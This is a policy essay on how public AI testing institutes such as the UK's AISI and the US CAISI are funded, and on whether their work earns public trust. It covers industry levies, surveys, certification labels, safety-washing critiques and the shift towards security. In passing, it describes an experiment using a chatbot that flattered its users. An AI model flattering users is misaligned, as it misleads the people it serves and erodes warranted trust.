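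Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn studied deadlines, not fees, but the industry obtained the deadlines in the same bargain as the fees. Congress must renew that bargain every five years, and the current version runs until September 2027, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. If it lapsed, the agency would lose the money that pays many of its reviewers, which gives companies a strong position in the negotiations. A levy with no expiry date would give AI developers less bargaining power.

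Deadlines can also exist without fees, as in the American AI Security Act, which would let a developer release its model if the NSA missed its review deadline. Missing an FDA deadline has a milder consequence, because the drug still can't be sold until it is approved. The evidence from drug reviews is therefore a reason to worry about the bill, regardless of who pays for the reviews.

Nuclear regulation is moving in the same direction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new rule caps what it can charge for certain reviews, following an executive order that calls for fee caps to enforce fixed deadlines. Once a review reaches the cap, the agency can't charge the applicant for further hours. This protects applicants from paying for wasted time, but it also gives managers a financial reason to finish a review that their staff think needs more time.

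### A levy on AI developers

The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100m a year for CAISI. That figure is not an estimate of the efficient level of spending, but the bill's lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July 2026 that CAISI would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

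For comparison, press reports put OpenAI's revenue run rate at over $40bn in August 2026 and Anthropic's at over $47bn in May. A run rate projects a company's recent revenue over a full year. Together the two come to over $87bn, and $100m is about 0.11% of that. If the companies split the $100m in proportion to revenue, OpenAI would pay about $46m and Anthropic about $54m.

These figures are too rough to set a bill. The run rates are unaudited, their dates are three months apart, and both companies were growing quickly. The companies may also count sales through partners differently. A government would do better to use audited revenue from the same past year. It would also charge other developers, such as Google, which would reduce these two companies' shares. But even if the estimate is off by several times, both companies could easily afford the levy.

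It is harder to decide how to divide the bill. In this invented example, three developers share a bill of $100m.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $60bn | $36bn | $4bn |
| Share of all computing power used for training | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Government tests in the year | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| **Bill if divided by revenue** | $60m | $36m | $4m |
| **Bill if divided by training compute** | $50m | $30m | $20m |
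| **Bill if divided by number of tests** | $25m | $50m | $25m |

A levy on revenue is the easiest to collect, because companies already keep accounts. At this rate it would barely affect companies' decisions, and it wouldn't discourage testing. But revenue is a poor measure of risk. Developer C might give away a powerful model that anyone can modify, while much of A's income comes from harmless office software. For a company like Google, the government would also have to separate AI revenue from other income, such as advertising, or charge for both.

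A levy on training compute would come closer to charging for the creation of powerful models. It would encourage developers to train more efficiently, which saves electricity but doesn't necessarily make a model safer. Officials would also have to check the developers' own figures. The levy would need to cover fine-tuning and other later training, so that developers couldn't avoid it by moving work to a later stage. New York's law already counts such training towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

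Charging for each test fits the polluter-pays principle best, since developers that need more testing pay more. It would work badly under the present voluntary system, because a company could save money by refusing to be tested. If tests were compulsory, a developer might save money by bundling many changes into one release. Testers could also raise more money by ordering unnecessary tests, unless someone else decided how many were needed.

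Any levy needs a threshold to exempt small companies. New York applies its heavier obligations to developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. With that threshold and the rate calculated above, a developer whose revenue just passed $500m would go from owing nothing to owing about $575,000. Charging the levy only on revenue above the threshold would avoid this jump.

A revenue threshold can also miss a company that spends heavily before it sells much. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that grew out of the Great American AI Act, has a "large" tier for developers with revenue above $50m and at least $1bn in AI development spending over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). A start-up with $100m in revenue and $2bn in spending would fall below New York's threshold but qualify for this tier.

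### What the American bills would charge

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) combines public money with charges on industry. The draft would authorise the $100m and let CAISI's director charge large developers and licensed auditors enough to recover the centre's costs, but no more. The centre could spend these fees without waiting for Congress to appropriate them. That would help, because the AI Security and Innovation Act ran into a House spending ceiling of $20m, Transformer reports. But the fees would protect the centre less from the administration than from a tight budget, because the director would set them and also answer to the Commerce Secretary.

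The sponsors later chose a much narrower charge. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the fee on large developers would cover only the cost of keeping a register of them. Developers would also pay for their own compliance audits, and the payment couldn't depend on the result. That rule would stop a developer from paying an auditor only if the result was favorable, but the developer could still hire a different auditor the following year. The public would pay for the government's oversight of the auditors.

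The Federation of American Scientists proposes that a federal clearinghouse assign accredited auditors and pay them from industry fees. Companies would then fund audits without choosing their auditors, as in the Gujarat trial. However, the fees would be voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad report could stay out. The clearinghouse would need to offer members something valuable, such as access to government contracts, or the fees would have to be compulsory.

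Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public budgets and industry fees for testing institutes and outside auditors. A sensible division would have developers pay for tests of their own models through a compulsory levy on revenue, while taxpayers fund research and tests of foreign models. To limit the industry's bargaining power, legislators could write the funding formula into permanent law and keep review deadlines out of funding negotiations. The formula would also have to increase funding as testing costs rise, or testing institutes would soon need to ask the same companies and politicians for more money.

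## Does public supply make AI development more legitimate?

Even if a testing institute with a secure budget found every serious flaw in a model, many people might still feel that companies were forcing AI on them. Ministers often say that public testing will build trust. Surveys and experiments offer some evidence of whether it does, but they can't show whether that trust would be justified.

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of a government's legitimacy. A decision has input legitimacy when people accept it because they, or representatives they can vote out, had a say in it. It has output legitimacy when people accept it because it solves a problem they share. Voters have no direct say over interest rates, for example, but many accept a central bank that keeps prices stable. Vivien Schmidt, another political scientist, later added throughput legitimacy,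 which depends on whether the decision-making process is fair, open and accountable. She argued that a good process can't make up for bad results or for shutting the public out, while a corrupt or biased one can cast doubt on both the public's input and the results.

### Who sets the task and who can check the work

British ministers created AISI in 2023 without an act of Parliament and have set its tasks ever since. Ministers answer to voters, so AISI has some input legitimacy, but the link between voters and AISI is weak. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, as Parker pointed out in *Great (public) expectations* (2025). AISI still can't make any of them hand over a model. In *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 50% of people said that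 current decisions about AI didn't represent their views and values, and 27% said they did.

Lau and colleagues report that more than half of US voters said in an NBC exit poll in November 2026 that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. Some may have cared mainly about data centres near their homes. The poll gives Congress a reason to debate what CAISI should do, but little guidance on what to decide.

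AISI has a stronger claim to output legitimacy. CEPA reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. CEPA probably overstates the danger when it writes that the flaws in GPT-5 would have let users develop biological weapons, because someone who gets forbidden advice from a chatbot still has to make the weapon. Nobody has measured how much harm AISI's work has prevented. Its claim also depends on people agreeing which harms matter, and someone who loses welfare payments because of faulty software gains little from tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons.

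As for throughput, All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* reports that anyone can inspect AISI's free test software, but that the institute keeps some details of its methods confidential so that developers can't game the tests. This secrecy is reasonable, but it makes the results harder for outsiders to check than the tools. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the British and American institutes using different tests. CAISI's procedure has been much harder to judge since the center reportedly stopped publishing its assessments.

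### Whom people trust to test AI

Three American surveys asked about oversight more directly. The polling company Gallup ran one, which Vigers and Lall describe in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, ran another (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). The third is Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*.

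| Survey | Sample | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 3,513 UK residents, October–November 2024 | Who should be most responsible for ensuring AI is used safely? | An independent regulator 58%; the companies developing AI 58% |
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March–April 2025 | "Who would you trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI? | "None of the above" was the most popular answer, followed by partnerships |
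| Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | Who should test and evaluate AI systems for safety before release? | Independent experts 72%; government 48%; each company 37% |
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, 18–19 June 2026 | Support for requiring companies to "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" | 89% support; 11% oppose |

The Gallup result is the most relevant, and it is awkward for supporters of government testing, but it doesn't show that the public favors private auditors. People could choose more than one answer, and many probably pictured independent experts rather than a firm that the developer had chosen and paid. Gallup also didn't offer them the option of a body like AISI, which employs experts inside government. The result suggests that more people would accept a public institute if it were independent of both ministers and developers.

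The RAND survey asked who should manage and operate advanced AI, which is a much larger role than testing it. Sargent and colleagues count "none of the above" answers as no opinion, but some of those respondents may have distrusted every option. Among respondents who chose an option, the most popular choices were multinational partnerships and partnerships between government and business. People who cared more about monitoring AI were more likely to favour multinational partnerships and less likely to favour private firms.

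In Britain, people aged 18 to 44 were more likely to give responsibility to companies, while those over 55 preferred a regulator. There was broader agreement about powers, with 88% saying it was important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm.

The British survey also asked what would make people more comfortable with AI. The most common answer was laws and regulations (72%, up from 62% two years earlier), followed by the right to appeal against an AI system's decision (65%). Support for laws was similar across the political spectrum, according to NatCen, the research organisation whose panel took part. However, people who expect a law to make them more comfortable may not feel any different once it passes.

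The very high figures in the Verasight poll also need some caution, because its question included no drawback. Gallup did include one, slower AI development, and 80% still wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, found that Americans would rather have its development determined by scientific organisations and government regulators than by technology companies.

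People who distrust AI companies don't necessarily trust the government more. In a Pew Research Center survey of American adults in August 2024, about six in ten had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and a similar share had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports that only 40% of British adults trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, in a poll of more than 2,000 people for the innovation charity Nesta. That poll was about government use of AI, but people who don't trust a government to use AI may also doubt its ability to judge AI.

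Public testing has expanded, but trust in AI has not visibly risen. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), which surveyed 3,152 American adults in June 2026, found that people were using AI more than a year earlier but that trust in it was low and had hardly changed. Most respondents had probably never heard of CAISI, so this is weak evidence about what a better-known institute could achieve.

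### Does a label change anyone's mind?

Experiments can isolate the effect of an official-looking label on trust, but their results are mixed. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302, and found that labels increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally made no difference, except that people trusted the system more if they trusted the institution that issued the seal. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews earlier research with similarly mixed results, including one study in which seals on shopping websites raised trust and another in which labels had no effect.

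If a seal's influence depends on trust in its issuer, a seal from a government institute would persuade people who trust the government but few others. If a president replaced the institute's head for political reasons, half the country could stop trusting its seal.

A label can also change what people think of a system without changing how they respond to it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot that flattered its users. Some people saw no label, some saw a notice that they were dealing with AI, and others saw a warning about the chatbot's flattery. The notice had almost no effect. The warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot's morals and performance, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and made them slightly less likely to want to return. But they had little effect on how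 far people followed its advice. Seals of approval might work differently from warnings, but the experiment is a reason not to treat a change in opinion as proof of safer use.

None of these studies tested an evaluation by AISI or CAISI, and they offer little evidence that labels help people identify better systems. When researchers randomly attach a label to one of two identical systems, any extra trust comes from the label rather than from quality. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* cites the idea of a tipping point, below which a label can raise trust in a system that doesn't seem trustworthy. If that is right, labels may raise trust most in the systems people had the most reason to doubt.

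People can learn from experience that a label is misleading, and they sometimes react harshly. The AI vendor OwnYourAI summarises research in which an unreliable system lost more trust if it was certified, because the certificate had raised expectations. This is second-hand evidence from a company's website, but it fits what happened after the credit rating agencies gave their top rating to bad mortgage securities. Learning from experience also won't help with rare disasters.

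Voluntary labels also let developers avoid being tested. In Pfeuffer's *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (2025), people placed a middling level of trust in products with no data-security label, so a developer that expects a bad result may do better by skipping the test. A compulsory label would remove that option.

### The charge of false reassurance

Critics worry that a public institute can make AI look legitimate without making it much safer or giving people more say. The British government may appear to have approved any model that AISI has tested, even though AISI doesn't certify models as safe. A customer who reads that government experts examined a model may not know that they mainly tested whether it could help with cyberattacks and weapons.

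Critics made this charge before the institutes had done most of their work. AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) criticised world leaders for lending their legitimacy to the British summit where Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, interviewed Elon Musk. *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* the same year, noted that large companies were investing in technical safety research while cutting teams that dealt with harm from existing systems.

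Chen (2023), policy director of the research institute Data & Society, argued in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that the word "safety" can turn a political argument into an administrative one. He drew on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. President Truman's administration promised Black Americans safety from "lawless" violence by white mobs. In Murakawa's account, this led reformers to focus on whether the police followed proper procedures, and the resulting modernised police forces helped fill prisons. Chen feared that campaigners against AI would likewise end up with audits and risk reports but no way to challenge constant surveillance at work or workers' loss of power.

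The comparison suggests, but doesn't establish, that audits displace other reforms. The EU, for example, has required risk assessments and also banned some uses of AI. The danger is greater where testing is the only policy. A test of whether a model can write computer viruses doesn't help a warehouse worker whose employer uses the same model to set an exhausting pace, and a passing result might make the employer's system look more respectable.

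Companies can also use safety work to resist regulation. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that developers' privacy tools, evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques also serve to influence the law. A developer could use a public institute in the same way, by telling legislators that no new law is needed because the government already tests its models.

Some supporters of growth present public trust as a means to it, which gives critics another reason for suspicion. A speaker quoted in the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* (2025) said that good governance and public engagement could build "the trust needed for the government's growth agenda". A government can reasonably want people to use helpful products, but if it values trust mainly because it increases sales, it may be satisfied with the appearance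 of safety, as O'Connor's account of public spending would predict. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, which sometimes means trusting less.

### How public findings help critics

Independent findings can also be used against developers and ministers. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants more public research because, in other industries, well-funded public institutions produce information that helps regulators enforce the law and campaigners take action. However, it has criticised AISI's tests as better suited to companies' interests than to the public's, and as poor at detecting harm to minority groups. A union or patients' group can't afford to test an advanced model, but if a public institute reports a flaw, they can cite the finding in a lawsuit or a newspaper, and the developer can't easily dismiss it as an opponent's work.

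When Anneliese Dodds asked in Parliament why testing hadn't stopped Grok from producing sexualised images, she was able to use AISI's limited role to question the voluntary system. Without a public institute, she would have had less to point to. But public testing supports this kind of scrutiny only if the findings are published. If only the developer sees a report, Dodds can't use it, while the developer may still be able to say that the government has tested its model.

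### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, according to a note to the institute's *Fourth progress report*. The government announced that the institute wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech, and created a team to study criminal uses of AI such as fraud and child abuse images. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name that June, when the Commerce Department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that the US administration went further that month in treating AI as a central part of national security. The Defense Department agreed with large technology companies to use their AI on classified networks.

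"Safety" has never had one agreed meaning. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covered discrimination and bias, with a California bill aimed at mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could meet one standard and fail the other. Wang thinks the vagueness is useful because it lets people with different worries work together, but warns that it also lets national security absorb the other concerns. For example, controls on selling chips to China can pass as a safety measure even if rivalry with China makes AI more dangerous.

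There is a good case for a narrower remit because UK AISI has limited staff, only governments can use secret intelligence in tests, and Britain already has regulators for discrimination and data protection. AISI still does some broader work. In June 2026 it published a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked, in five languages and in both text and speech.

But this case holds only if somebody else tests for the harms that AISI leaves out. In the Ada Lovelace survey, only 18% of people had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, but 59% were worried about it, up from 44% two years earlier. More than half of Black and Asian respondents were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39% of the public. Testing a general-purpose model reveals little about a benefits system built on it, so the Ada Lovelace Institute wants AISI to help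 regulators test particular products where people use them.

A shift towards security doesn't guarantee good security testing. The AI Now Institute welcomed signs that AISI might examine the dangers of using advanced models in defence, but warned that superficial scrutiny could lead to those systems being cleared too early. It also said that the evaluators had to be insulated from industry partnerships.

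Security work also brings secrecy. Suppose CAISI finds in a classified test that a model can help someone spread a disease, and the developer fixes it. The public is safer but has no more reason to trust CAISI, because an institute that had found nothing would look the same from outside.

In a hypothetical example, a citizen thinks an institute is equally likely to be thorough or lax. A thorough institute would find a serious flaw in 60% of models, and a lax institute in 10%.

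| What the citizen sees | Chance that the institute is thorough |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because all results are secret | 50% |
| A published flaw in one model | 86% |
| Three published results in a row with no serious flaw | 8% |

The 86% comes from dividing 0.6 by the sum of 0.6 and 0.1. The probability of three clean results is 0.4³, or 0.064, for the thorough institute and 0.9³, or 0.729, for the lax one, so the chance that the institute is thorough is 0.064 divided by 0.793, or about 8%. Finding serious flaws in a model is therefore evidence that the institute is thorough, at least while most models have such flaws. If models became much safer, a run of clean results would be weaker evidence that the institute is lax.

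Governments can reduce this problem without publishing instructions for attackers. An institute could publish how many serious flaws it found, their general types and how many the developer fixed, and release more detail later. Legislators with security clearance could question its staff in private, as Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee does with the spy agencies. The public would then rely on those legislators, which is better than relying on the institute's word.

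### Telling earned trust from the appearance of safety

Public testing earns trust when outsiders can see the testing institute do things that an institute existing only for show would avoid. Publishing bad news is the easiest of these to observe. Outsiders can look for a finding that hurt a large developer or embarrassed a minister, then check whether the institute kept its director, budget and access to models.

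The institute should also make clear what it didn't test. It is useful for a hospital to know that testers checked whether the model would help with cyberattacks, but not whether it showed racial bias or made errors in medical advice. If a developer advertises that the government has tested its model, and the institute doesn't correct the impression that it approved the product, the test mostly provides reassurance.

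Findings should also lead to action, and a published retest can confirm that a developer fixed a flaw. Another competent tester should be able to examine the same version and reach a similar result. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) recommends regular reviews of consistency between certifiers, independent oversight, and openness about methods and conflicts of interest.

Input legitimacy can also be checked by looking at who has added to the list of tests. If only ministers and developers have, the public has had little say in what counts as safe. Unions, patients' groups and people who receive welfare payments should be able to propose a harm for testing and get a public answer, even if the answer is no. In the Ada Lovelace survey, 48% of respondents in Northern Ireland wanted an oversight committee with citizen involvement to share responsibility for safe AI, though the sample there was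 small.

By these measures, AISI has earned some trust through its published findings and its refusal to certify models as safe, but the public has had little influence over its agenda. Outsiders can't make the same judgement about CAISI while its results stay secret. Neither institute should judge itself mainly by opinion polls, because an honest report of a dangerous flaw in a model ought to make people trust that model less.
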